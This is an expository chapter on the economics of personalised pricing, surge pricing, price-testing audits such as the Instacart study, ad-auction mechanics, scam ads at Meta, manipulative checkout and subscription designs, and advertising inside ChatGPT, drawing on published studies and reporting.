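In market data, the effect of pricing software is hard to separate from other differences between the firms that adopt it and those that don't. A firm can avoid this problem by quoting random prices to similar customers, so that any difference in how many buy must come from the price or from chance. Such experiments need the firm's cooperation and cover only its own customers. Outsiders can instead audit a firm by having many people look up the same product at the same time and comparing the prices they see. An audit can measure price differences but not what the product is worth to buyers, so it cannot measure consumer surplus.

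### Random prices at ZipRecruiter

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) report two experiments they ran in 2015 with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site that is free for job seekers and charges employers a monthly subscription. They studied small employers, typically with fewer than 50 staff, that had not subscribed before, so the "consumers" in their results are businesses rather than households.

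In the first experiment, ZipRecruiter quoted each of 7,867 employers one of ten monthly prices at random. Its usual price was $99. The table shows five of the ten prices.

| Monthly price | Share who subscribed | Revenue per employer quoted |
|---|---|---|
| $19 | 36% | $7 |
| $99 | 24% | $24 |
| $199 | 18% | $36 |
| $249 | 17% | $42 |
| $399 | 11% | $44 |

Doubling ZipRecruiter's price from $99 to $199 reduced the number of subscribers by only a quarter. An extra subscriber costs the company almost nothing to serve, so revenue is nearly the same as profit, and $99 was far below the most profitable price.

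Dubé and Misra then estimated what each employer would pay. Before seeing a price, employers had answered questions about their location, type of business, the job they wanted to fill and the benefits they offered. The researchers turned these answers into 133 variables and used machine learning to find which ones predicted a subscription. In their model, the chance that an employer subscribes at price p is

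e^(a − bp) / (1 + e^(a − bp)),

where a measures how much the employer wants the service and b how sensitive it is to price. Both depend on the employer's answers. If two employers have the same a but one is half as sensitive to price, its most profitable price is twice as high.

According to the model, the best single price was $327, which would raise revenue per employer by 55%, from $25 to $39. Personalised prices, ranging from $126 to $6,292, would raise it by a further 19%, to $47.

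The second experiment tested the model on new customers. ZipRecruiter's managers would not charge anyone more than $499, partly because they feared losing goodwill. The company quoted $99 to about a quarter of 5,315 small employers, $249 to another quarter, and a personalised price to the rest. Revenue per employer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalised prices. The model had predicted all three figures to within $3.

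Personalised prices therefore brought in 10% more than the $249 price did, a difference not quite statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.069). ZipRecruiter never charged $327 or any price above $499, so the predicted gain of 19% remains untested.

### How most customers can gain while customers as a group lose

Personalised prices reduced consumer surplus by 25% compared with the best single price, $327, even though 63% of employers would have received a quote below that. Dubé and Misra's 2017 working paper had estimated the reduction at 23%.

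Most customers could gain while customers as a group lost because the losses were larger than the gains. If 63 customers each gain $50 and the other 37 each lose $150, the group loses $2,400. ZipRecruiter's quotes were at most about $200 below $327, but some were thousands of dollars above it.

The 63% figure also counts every employer quoted a lower price, whether or not it subscribed. Only about 12% of employers would have subscribed under either scheme, and an employer that would have refused both prices gained nothing from the lower one.

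Most of the estimated loss comes from very high prices. With the $499 cap, personalised prices reduced consumer surplus by 2%, compared with 25% without it, and still raised revenue by 8%. The 25% estimate is less certain because it depends on what employers would have done at prices that ZipRecruiter never tested. The model implies that an average subscriber at $327 would have had a surplus of roughly $800, although the highest price in the first experiment was $399. In about 6% of the model's estimates, a higher price did not reduce the chance of a sale, and Dubé and Misra had to adjust these before they could calculate prices. They repeated the analysis with neural networks, which rarely produced such estimates, and total consumer surplus still fell.

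Whether customers did worse also depends on how much weight each one gets. Employers with full-time jobs and generous benefits tended to receive higher prices, and small employers with part-time jobs tended to receive lower ones. Consumer surplus counts every dollar equally, while a geometric mean counts equal percentage changes equally, so a rise in one customer's surplus from $10 to $20 offsets a fall in another's from $200 to $100. By the geometric mean, personalised prices without the cap made customers 1% better off. By a harmonic mean, which gives even more weight to customers with little surplus, the gain was 39%. The usual reason for such weights is that a dollar matters more to a poor person, but this applies less clearly to companies, since a small firm can have a wealthy owner.

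### Which price to compare with

The effect on customers also depends on what they would have paid without personalisation.

| Personalised prices | Compared with | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | Best single price, $327 | −25% |
| Capped at $499 | Best single price, $327 | −2% |
| Capped at $499 | Single price ZipRecruiter adopted, $249 | −11% |
| No cap | Original price, $99 | −47% (working paper) |

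Dubé and Misra mainly use $327 as the baseline, arguing that ZipRecruiter would eventually have learned its most profitable price anyway. But the company chose $249, which its managers thought customers would accept more readily, and kept that price for years. Every personalised price was higher than the original $99, so no customer gained relative to that price.

The working paper's figures imply that about two-thirds of the 47% fall came from replacing $99 with the best single price. That step required only a random price test and no personal data, so a ban on personalised prices would not have prevented it. The relevant baseline for judging such a ban is the price the firm would charge under it, which for ZipRecruiter was probably closer to $249 than to $327.

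Limiting the data firms may use is a milder alternative to a ban, and its results were mixed. Dubé and Misra sorted the employers' answers into six groups and calculated prices for 62 combinations of them. All 62 lowered consumer surplus compared with a price of $327, by between 13% and about 30%, although in theory the right grouping of buyers can raise it without reducing profit. At least one combination lowered it more than using all the data did. Prices based only on the benefits an employer offered left customers worse off than prices that also used its type of business and the number of jobs it wanted to fill.

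Each experiment lasted only a few weeks, and customers did not know that their answers affected the price. If they found out, some might answer differently. Dubé and Misra think this unlikely at ZipRecruiter, because the site uses the same answers to match employers with applicants, so a false answer would bring worse candidates. Dubé and Misra also did not expect rival sites to react. Rivals with similar data might have competed for the employers facing the highest prices.

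### Personalised taxi fares

Ride-hailing apps learn about customers from their repeated choices, which may reveal more than a sign-up form does. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) studies 1.9 million ride requests on Liftago, a taxi app in Prague. When someone requests a ride, the app typically asks four nearby drivers to bid. The rider sees each driver's price and waiting time, and can accept one bid or decline them all. Liftago keeps 10% of the fare.

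Someone who repeatedly pays extra for the nearest car shows that they value the time saved more than the extra fare. From such choices, Buchholz and colleagues estimated that riders would pay about $13 on average to avoid an hour of waiting. The quarter who valued time most would pay about 3.5 times as much as the quarter who valued it least.

Liftago did not personalise its fares. The researchers instead used these estimates to simulate what would happen on evening trips along the app's most common route if the app set fares itself and paid drivers separately.

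| Who sets the fare, and on what basis | Requests that lead to a ride | Average fare | Platform profit | Driver profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, by auction | 62.6% | $6.18 | $0.42m | $1.09m | $1.11m |
| Platform, without rider data | 47.1% | $6.63 | $1.17m | $0.26m | $0.74m |
| Platform, from each rider's preferences | 50.5% | $6.57 | $1.26m | $0.29m | $0.72m |
| Platform, by waiting time | 47.8% | $6.51 | $1.18m | $0.25m | $0.75m |

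Once the platform controlled fares, personalising them raised its profit by about 8% and drivers' profit by 13%. Total consumer surplus fell by just over 2%, although 62.5% of riders were better off. As at ZipRecruiter, only a minority were worse off. Surplus nearly tripled for the riders most sensitive to both price and waiting, and halved for those least sensitive to both.

Compared with the existing auction, however, personalised fares reduced consumer surplus by 35%. Nearly all of that loss occurred when the platform took over pricing, before it used any data about individual riders. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare*, a summary by the same researchers, concludes that the platform's market power may threaten riders and drivers more than its use of their data. The platform's incentives in the simulation support this, since control over fares was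 worth about $750,000 to it and personalisation added only about $90,000.

A platform can also get some of the benefit of personalisation without personal data. In the last row of the table, fares depend on how soon the car arrives, and riders choose whether to pay more for a faster pickup. Consumer surplus was 1.7% higher than when fares did not depend on waiting time, and the platform's profit was also slightly higher. Uber and Lyft already offer discounts to riders who are willing to wait.

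These results are less secure than the ZipRecruiter ones because nobody has tested the simulated fares on real riders. The simulation assumes that the platform knows each rider's preferences, but if real riders learned that choosing the fastest car would raise their later fares, some might start choosing slower ones. It also assumes that drivers stay when their pay falls. That is reasonable for Liftago, whose drivers earn most of their income elsewhere, but many drivers might leave a larger platform. Buchholz and colleagues suggest that Liftago may keep fares low to attract more users in the long run, a motive that their model leaves out.

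### Surge pricing at Uber

Surge pricing is a form of dynamic pricing that raises fares when many people want a ride and few drivers are free. A fixed fare can be too low on a rainy Friday night, when people cannot find a car, and too high on a quiet Tuesday morning, when drivers sit idle.

*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing* (Castillo, 2025) uses Uber's data to model riders' demand, drivers' supply and how the app matches them. It compares surge pricing with uniform fares whose overall level Uber still chooses.

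| Group | Effect of surge pricing, as a share of gross revenue |
|---|---|
| Riders | +3.57% |
| Drivers | −0.98% |
| Uber's current profit | −0.50% |
| Total welfare | +2.15% |

For every $100 of gross revenue, riders gained $3.57 and drivers lost 98 cents. Riders at all income levels gained. Drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women.

Surge pricing therefore helped riders on average, although it gets most of its attention for high fares. A rider who can travel only at busy times could still lose. The fall in Uber's current profit suggests that Uber had some other aim, such as growth, though the estimate cannot establish what it was.

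Like the Liftago results, these estimates come from a model, because nobody can observe Uber with and without surge pricing in the same city at the same time. They have changed as Castillo revised the work. In the 2020 draft, the estimated gain was 5.25% of gross revenue for riders and 1.59% in total. In both versions, riders gained and surge pricing raised total welfare.

### The Instacart audit

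These studies depended on detailed company data. In September 2025, Consumer Reports, More Perfect Union and the think tank Groundwork Collaborative investigated the grocery-delivery service Instacart from the outside. They recruited 437 volunteers for five tests, each covering one Safeway or Target store (Groundwork Collaborative, *Same Cart Different Price*, 2025). In each test, the volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items in their online baskets at the same time and took screenshots of the prices, but did not buy anything. The researchers discarded incomplete or incorrect submissions and analysed the remaining 193.

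Shoppers saw several prices for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Differences in whole baskets were smaller, about 7% on average, because a shopper could see a high price for one item and a low price for another. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

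Some shoppers also saw different discounts for the same final price. Everyone at the Seattle store could buy a box of crackers for $3.99, but the crossed-out original price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69. A higher original price makes the discount look larger, which could persuade some people to buy.

### Tests or personal prices?

The volunteers' survey answers suggest that the prices were part of a random test. Groundwork Collaborative found that age, race, gender and income did not explain the price differences, and neither did how often people had used Instacart, which it checked only for the Target stores. Most shoppers also fell into a few groups in which everyone saw the same price for every item, whereas prices tailored to individuals would probably vary more. Fourteen volunteers shopped from the same conference room and still saw different prices, so location alone did not explain the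 differences.

In its reply to the researchers, Instacart said it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, and did not use personal or demographic data. It said that ten retailers were running such tests and that most customers saw the standard price.

Gardner and Gedye (2026), who are from the organisations behind the audit, dispute parts of Instacart's answer in their presentation *Same Cart Different Price*. They note that 92% of shoppers in a test were shown a basket price above the lowest. That does not contradict Instacart, because the standard price need not be the lowest. For one brand of crackers at the Seattle store, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price, $4.89, which may have been the standard price, with the lower prices being test discounts.

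Their evidence from patents is harder to dismiss. Patents held by Instacart and Eversight, the price-testing company it bought in 2022, describe using age, income and past purchases. Instacart told them that the patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality". The patents show that the companies thought of these methods, but not that they use them.

The audit cannot rule out personalisation. With fewer than 40 usable submissions per store on average, it could have missed a modest link between income and price. Instacart also has far more detailed data on its customers than the volunteers' survey collected. Auditors could test for personalisation directly by creating pairs of accounts that differ in one respect, such as past purchases, and checking whether prices differ more within these pairs than between identical accounts. They would need many pairs to distinguish personalisation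 from random price tests.

### From price gaps to household bills

The audit's most widely quoted result is that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. Groundwork Collaborative started from Instacart's estimate that such a household spends $363 per person a month on groceries, or $17,424 a year. Seven percent of that is about $1,220.

This figure is roughly the difference in spending between a household that always sees the lowest basket price and one that always sees the highest, assuming that both buy all their groceries through Instacart and that the tests continue all year. If Instacart assigned people to tests at random and changed the groups over time, most households would fall somewhere in between. The figure is an upper estimate of the gap between two shoppers and does not measure how much the tests added to the average bill.

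To calculate that, the researchers would need to know what Instacart would have charged without the tests. A test does not necessarily harm shoppers as a group. In the earlier single-seller example, consumer surplus is 800 when everyone faces a price of 60. If half the buyers face 50 and the other half 70, the average price is the same but consumer surplus rises to 850, because more people buy at 50 than at 70. The test is still unfair to those who face 70, and all buyers may lose later if the seller uses the results to set a higher price for everyone. Instacart advertised that Eversight's software could raise a store's sales by 1–3% and its profit on additional sales by 2–5%, but these figures do not show whether prices rose on average.

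The tests at Target also show that it is not always obvious who sets an online price. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge for its own costs, and that it had been testing how large that charge should be.

Instacart ended all its tests of item prices on 22 December 2025, saying that they had left some people "questioning the prices they see". It denied that the tests had been dynamic or surveillance pricing. It said that families shopping for the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, Instacart also still lets retailers and food brands test promotions and discounts, so two shoppers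 may pay different amounts for the same item if only one gets a discount. Instacart had told Groundwork Collaborative that brands may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on such offers, so personalisation is more likely in its discounts than in its listed prices.

### How common are personalised prices?

Personalised pricing is technically possible and can be profitable, but there is little good evidence on how widely firms use it. Dubé and Misra wrote that its extent was unknown, and most of the personalised pricing in the Bank of England's later survey took simple forms such as loyalty schemes.

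The most detailed official evidence concerns the companies that supply pricing tools. In January 2025 the FTC (2025) published early staff findings based on documents from six of them: Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey. Together they had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops, travel companies and online casinos. Their tools could use a shopper's location, past purchases, mouse movements and how much of a video they had watched. Several suppliers said their products raised clients' revenue by 2–5% or margins by 1–4%.

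These findings are stronger evidence of what the tools can do than of how shops use them. Some of the 250 clients may have used the tools only to set one price per store, or to choose which products to show first. Many of the examples are hypothetical, such as a shop that shows new parents higher-priced baby thermometers based on their postcode and the time of purchase. Some suppliers disputed that their products set individual prices. The claims about gains come from the suppliers' own documents and marketing, and a higher margin can result from lower costs as well as higher prices.

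FTC staff acknowledged they had not yet established the effects on prices. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who later became chairman, dissented from the decision to publish. He argued that the FTC should have let its staff finish the work and issue a final report based on facts. Groundwork Collaborative says the Trump administration then shelved the investigation.

Campaigners see the findings as proof that personalised pricing has already spread. Lindsay Owens, head of Groundwork Collaborative, told a Senate subcommittee in August 2026 that companies were using these tools across major industries. Her examples include the dating app Tinder, which charged higher subscription prices to people over 30, and the tutoring company Princeton Review, which charged more in postcodes with large Asian populations. In another case, travel sites listed a New York hotel room at more than $800 a night for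 someone browsing from San Francisco and $318 for someone in Kansas City.

These cases show that some firms have charged people more because of their age or where they live. They come from investigations that set out to find price differences, so they cannot show how common the practice is. Some of Owens's other examples are not personalised prices. The travel site Orbitz showed Mac users more expensive hotels, a form of steering. In another example, a study found higher ride-hailing fares for trips to or from neighbourhoods with more Black residents. Those fares may be discriminatory in their effects, but they depended on the trip rather than the passenger.

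On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) opened an inquiry and ordered nine large airlines, ride-hailing companies and food-delivery firms to provide detailed information on personalised pricing. Unlike the 2025 findings, this inquiry covers companies that sell directly to the public. Their records could show which data affect a price, which auditors can only infer from screenshots. To estimate the effect on consumers, the FTC would also need to know what the companies would charge without those data.

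## Evidence from deployed advertising and online selling

An advertising platform rarely sets the price of what it advertises, but its automated auction influences which products and sellers a person considers.

### How the auction picks an ad

Meta's auction gives each competing ad a score. Dotidot's *Meta Ads auction*, a guide from a company that sells advertising software, writes the formula roughly as

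total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality.

The bid is the most the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a click or a sale. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that showing this person the ad will produce that result. According to *How to structure for scale on Facebook*, a guide from Marin Software, another supplier, the quality score draws on viewers' feedback, including whether they hide the ad, and on checks for low-quality features. The ad with the highest total wins.

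Suppose three online shops want to advertise the same running shoes to the same person. Two are honest and would spend $50 to supply the shoes. The third is a fake that takes the money and sends nothing. Each shop bids its whole profit on a sale, the most it could pay without making a loss.

| Shop | Price | Bid | Chance of a sale | Bid × chance | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | $70 | $20 | 2% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
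| Dearer | $80 | $30 | 1.5% | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Fake | $50 | $50 | 1% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The bid multiplied by the chance of a sale is the profit a shop expects from showing its ad once, before paying for the ad. Without the quality score, the auction would therefore pick the ad with the highest expected profit. The more expensive shop would beat the cheaper one, where a buyer would save $10. The quality scores reverse that order, but the fake shop still wins because it spends nothing on shoes.

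The formula reflects consumers' interests through the quality score and the predicted response, since people buy more often when a product suits them and the price is good. But a higher markup also raises the total score, because it lets the seller bid more. The buyer's experience after the sale counts only if it leads to complaints or fewer purchases later. The formula does not consider offers from sellers that did not bid, even if they are better.

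In the model in *Targeted advertising as an implicit recommendation and personal data optout* (2023), more accurate prediction leaves consumers worse off when an advertiser can set its own price, because the advertiser targets more precisely and charges more.

### Prices and sellers behind targeted ads

If high markups help ads win auctions, the products in targeted ads may be worse value than those a search would find. Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022), in *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, tested this by showing participants products from ads they had seen while browsing, competing products from unpaid search results, and products from ads aimed at other people. They compared prices, outside ratings of the sellers and participants' opinions. Presenting the work, Acquisti argued that the high click rates of targeted ads mainly show that the ads save people time searching,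 and are little evidence of whether people end up better off.

Jiang, who discussed the study at an FTC conference, summarised it as finding that the targeted ads led to lower-quality sellers and potentially higher prices than the search results. Julia Angwin reported in the *New York Times* in 2023 that the advertised products were roughly 10% more expensive and more than twice as likely to come from a poorly rated seller. Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers, reported in its summary *Is behavioral advertising good for consumers* (2023) that participants were also less familiar with the sellers in the ads.

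The comparison does not show that targeting raised anyone's prices. A seller that ranks well in search results needs ads less, so advertisers may be weaker sellers to begin with. Some will be new firms with few ratings, and Jiang notes that small sellers may benefit from targeted ads. An ad can also introduce a product the person would never have searched for. But the findings give someone who already knows what they want a good reason to search before buying from an ad.

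### Who sees which ad

The auction can also give people unequal access to offers, even when the advertiser wants to reach everyone. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and targeted it at both men and women. About 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, so lower interest among women does not explain the gap. Other advertisers bid more to reach young women, so the same bid won fewer chances to show them the ad.

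Predicted response can have a similar effect. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, bought job ads on Facebook and specified the same audience for each. The audience that saw the ads was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. The researchers also made some images almost fully transparent, so that people saw a blank picture but software could still read it. Delivery was skewed in much the same way as with visible images. Viewers could not have been reacting to the hidden images, so the system was using their content to predict who would respond.

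In both studies the automation caused the skew, because the advertisers had asked for neutral delivery and the researchers found no sign that anyone at the platform had chosen the audiences. But managers had chosen the objective, which gave no weight to who was left out. Skewed delivery of shoe ads may spare people ads that don't interest them, but it matters more for jobs, housing or loans, where someone who never sees an offer may lose a valuable opportunity.

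### Scam ads at Meta

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents (article reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. According to another document, its platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower because the estimate included many legitimate ads, but he did not provide a revised figure.

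Part of the harm came from the automated system. According to the documents, someone who clicks on a scam ad is likely to be shown more, because the personalisation software treats the click as a sign of interest. The people most easily deceived may therefore see the most scam ads, without anyone at Meta intending it.

Meta's managers decided how much advertising fraud to tolerate. The company banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% probability that the advertiser was committing fraud. At 95%, the odds of fraud are 19 to 1, so this threshold makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as letting a scammer continue. Few victims would weigh the two errors that way. Some large advertisers could also collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

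According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of the year. Meta earned an estimated $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads that carried higher legal risk, according to another document. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

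Meta made suspected scammers below the 95% threshold pay more to win auctions, a practice it called "penalty bids". In the running-shoe example, suppose the auction counts only 80% of the fake shop's bid. The fake shop's total falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and the cheaper shop wins. But if the fake ad were more convincing and 1.5% of viewers bought, its total would be 0.60 and it would still win. In an auction where the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, the scammer would then pay $40 per sale instead of $32. The penalty thus removes some scam ads and earns the platform more from those that remain. Stone said that in Meta's tests, scam reports fell and total ad revenue fell slightly.

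Meta's business with Chinese advertisers provides the clearest evidence of what managers could change. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of revenue from these advertisers that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Meta used automated auctions throughout, so the changes in enforcement are more likely to explain the fall and rise. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% worldwide over 18 months.

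### Late fees and unwanted subscriptions

Some of the best evidence of divergence in online selling comes from page designs that people created and software only tested. In 2015 the ticket marketplace StubHub randomly showed some users the full price from the start and others a lower price, with fees added at checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2021), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, found that users who saw the fees only at checkout spent about 21% more and were about 14% more likely to buy. They also chose better, more expensive seats. StubHub then showed all users the fees only at checkout.

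These buyers saw the full price before they paid, unlike the careless hotel guests in the model of hidden charges. But because StubHub assigned users at random, the extra sales must have come from the order in which users saw the information. Some buyers would presumably have chosen differently if they had known the total while comparing seats. Blake and colleagues found that even experienced users were affected, so learning gave only partial protection.

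Managers designed both pages and chose between them. Software running the same test to maximise revenue would have selected the same page, and could have repeated the process for every button and message on the site.

Amazon's Prime subscription is a case where managers' decisions mattered most. In 2023 the FTC sued the company for enrolling people without their clear consent and making it hard to leave. It alleged that cancelling took at least six clicks across four pages, a process Amazon staff called "Iliad" after Homer's long poem. It also alleged that executives had slowed or rejected simpler designs because they would reduce subscriptions.

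In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. Days later, the company agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, for which about 35 million customers were eligible. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing and said that it and its executives had always followed the law. If some subscribers don't know they have signed up, the number of subscribers is a poor measure of the service's value to customers.

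### Facebook with and without ads

None of these cases shows how advertising affects the typical user. Since 2013, Facebook has shown no newsfeed ads to a random 0.5% of its users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this group to estimate whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users.

Researchers surveyed 53,083 Facebook users in 13 countries in 2022. They offered each user a random amount between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and Facebook paid some of those who accepted and stayed away. The researchers estimated the amount at which half of users would accept from the share who refused at each price. That amount was $31.95 for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

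The estimate is precise enough to rule out a large effect on the median user. Ads could lower Facebook's monthly value by up to about $3.06 or raise it by up to $1.25. A loss of $3.06 would be about a tenth of what the median user thinks Facebook is worth, but about 60% of the $5.12 a month that Facebook then earned from each European user. People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. The ads may have annoyed them, or led them to other sites they wanted to visit.

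The survey measured how much people valued Facebook, not the things they bought through it. Someone who overpaid for shoes after seeing an ad might value Facebook just as much as before. The median would also barely change if a small number of people lost a lot of money to scams, so the result is compatible with the Reuters findings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, five of whom worked for Meta during the research, point out that they studied what happens when one person stops seeing ads while everyone else continues. If nobody saw ads, Facebook would have to find other income, and the products on sale and their prices might change.

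Ads can be more welcome when people are already looking for something. *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (Sahni and Zhang, 2024) analyses an experiment in which a search engine made ads less prominent for some of 3.3 million American users. Those who saw the more prominent ads used the search engine more, and the difference persisted after the experiment ended. More prominent ads also sent more visitors to newer websites. This may explain part of their appeal, since unpaid results tend to favour established sites.

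### What shoppers and small sellers lose without targeting

The advertising industry argues that restricting targeted ads would hurt consumers and advertisers and threaten free online services (summarised in Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*). There is good evidence that advertisers would be hurt. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) compared ads that Meta delivered using data on people's purchases elsewhere with ads delivered without it. Losing the data would raise the typical cost of winning a new customer by about a third, and small advertisers appeared to be hurt more than large ones.

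Higher advertising costs can harm shoppers indirectly if they keep new sellers out of the market. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Deisenroth, Manjeer and colleagues (2024), who found evidence that a fall in the effectiveness of digital ads led to more concentrated markets and higher prices in the United States. Meta employees also took part in that research, so the company had an interest in the result.

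Shoppers who click on a targeted ad may therefore pay more than they would after a search, even if such ads lower prices generally by helping small firms compete. The comparison by Schnadower Mustri and colleagues cannot measure this wider benefit, because competition from advertisers would also lower the prices in the search results.

Personal data can also directly help shoppers find products. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on more than 500,000 customers of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. When the company stopped using personal data to choose homepage products, the recommendations became less varied, clicks on them fell by about three-quarters, and the value of homepage sales fell by about four-fifths. Some customers probably found what they wanted by searching instead, so these figures overstate the loss.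 They still suggest that most people found the personalised recommendations more useful.

### When a firm looks further ahead

Some of the conflict between platforms and users comes from measuring results over too short a time. Google's revenue from search ads depends on the number of searches, the ads shown per search, the clicks per ad and the price of each click. A test can increase the ads per search immediately. If the extra ads are poor, people gradually learn to ignore all ads, but the resulting fall in clicks may not appear until long after the test has ended.

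Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, developed a way to measure how Google users learn from the ads they see to click more or less often. They showed one group of users more or worse ads than another for weeks or months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier. Users clicked less after seeing poor ads and more after seeing relevant ads that led to good websites.

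The researchers used these results to predict long-term effects from short tests, and Google changed its objective accordingly. It gave more weight to quality in its auction and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages. Hohnhold and colleagues concluded that showing fewer ads could maintain or raise long-term revenue. Google was still pursuing profit, but pursuing it over a longer period brought its interests closer to those of its users.

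The same approach showed more harm from ads at the music service Pandora. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018) varied the number of ads that almost 35 million listeners heard over 21 months. More ads reduced listening, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have found. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this work as evidence that responses can change over time. More ads also persuaded more listeners to pay for the ad-free version, so a firm that counts this income may decide to annoy the listeners who don't pay, even if it looks years ahead.

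Google's method would also record no damage if people kept clicking because they never discovered that they had overpaid.

### Advertising inside chatbots

Chatbots give advertisers a new place to reach people who are deciding what to buy. Google began showing ads in AI Overviews, its AI-written answers to searches, on desktop in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States for logged-in adults using the free version or the low-cost Go subscription.

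OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports $1 billion in annualised ad revenue by the end of August, less than 200 days after ChatGPT ads launched. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's rules for ads. Ads must not influence answers, which OpenAI says it optimises for what is "most helpful to you". Each ad is labelled and appears separately from the answer. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads, but gives advertisers only totals, such as how many people clicked. Users can turn personalisation off, and those on the free version can avoid ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

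The software that picks ChatGPT's ads runs separately from the system that writes its answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to find possible ads, and a language model also reads the chat and suggests candidates. An auction then weighs advertisers' bids by relevance to the conversation, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Advertisers can pay per view or per click. As in Meta's auction, a relevant ad has an advantage, but users can't tell from an ad's relevance whether the price is fair.

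Keeping ads out of answers is the most important of these rules, because in the laboratory experiment on e-books, chatbots steered people strongly only when instructed to persuade them. But advertising might affect users in ways the rule does not cover, and OpenAI can change its policies. At launch, OpenAI did not allow ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. By August it was allowing some health and finance ads, and it had changed its rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026).

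Evidence on the effects of ChatGPT's ads is still thin. In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users rarely dismissed ads. It did not publish the figures, and the test was less than seven weeks old, perhaps too short for people to learn to distrust or ignore the ads. The pressure to earn more from each user was also low. Even at the end of August, revenue was only about $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users, compared with the $3.18 a month Facebook earned per user in early 2022. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that people clicked on the ads at a reasonable rate but that the results after the click disappointed advertisers. If so, clicks were a poor proxy for what advertisers wanted, and probably for what users wanted too.

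The first detailed outside audit of ChatGPT's ads appeared in August. Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races, and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations, about one ad per 35 conversations. According to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, a trade-press account of the study, the ads were clearly separate from the answers. That supports OpenAI's claim about how it displays ads, but it cannot show whether advertising affects what the answers recommend. Auditors could test this by asking the same questions many times from accounts with and without ads and comparing the products ChatGPT suggests.

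Accounts associated with lower incomes saw more ads. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of household income, or about 18% for each additional $10,000. The researchers found no significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They could not tell whether the income pattern came from advertisers' targeting, OpenAI's software or differences in the simulated conversations.

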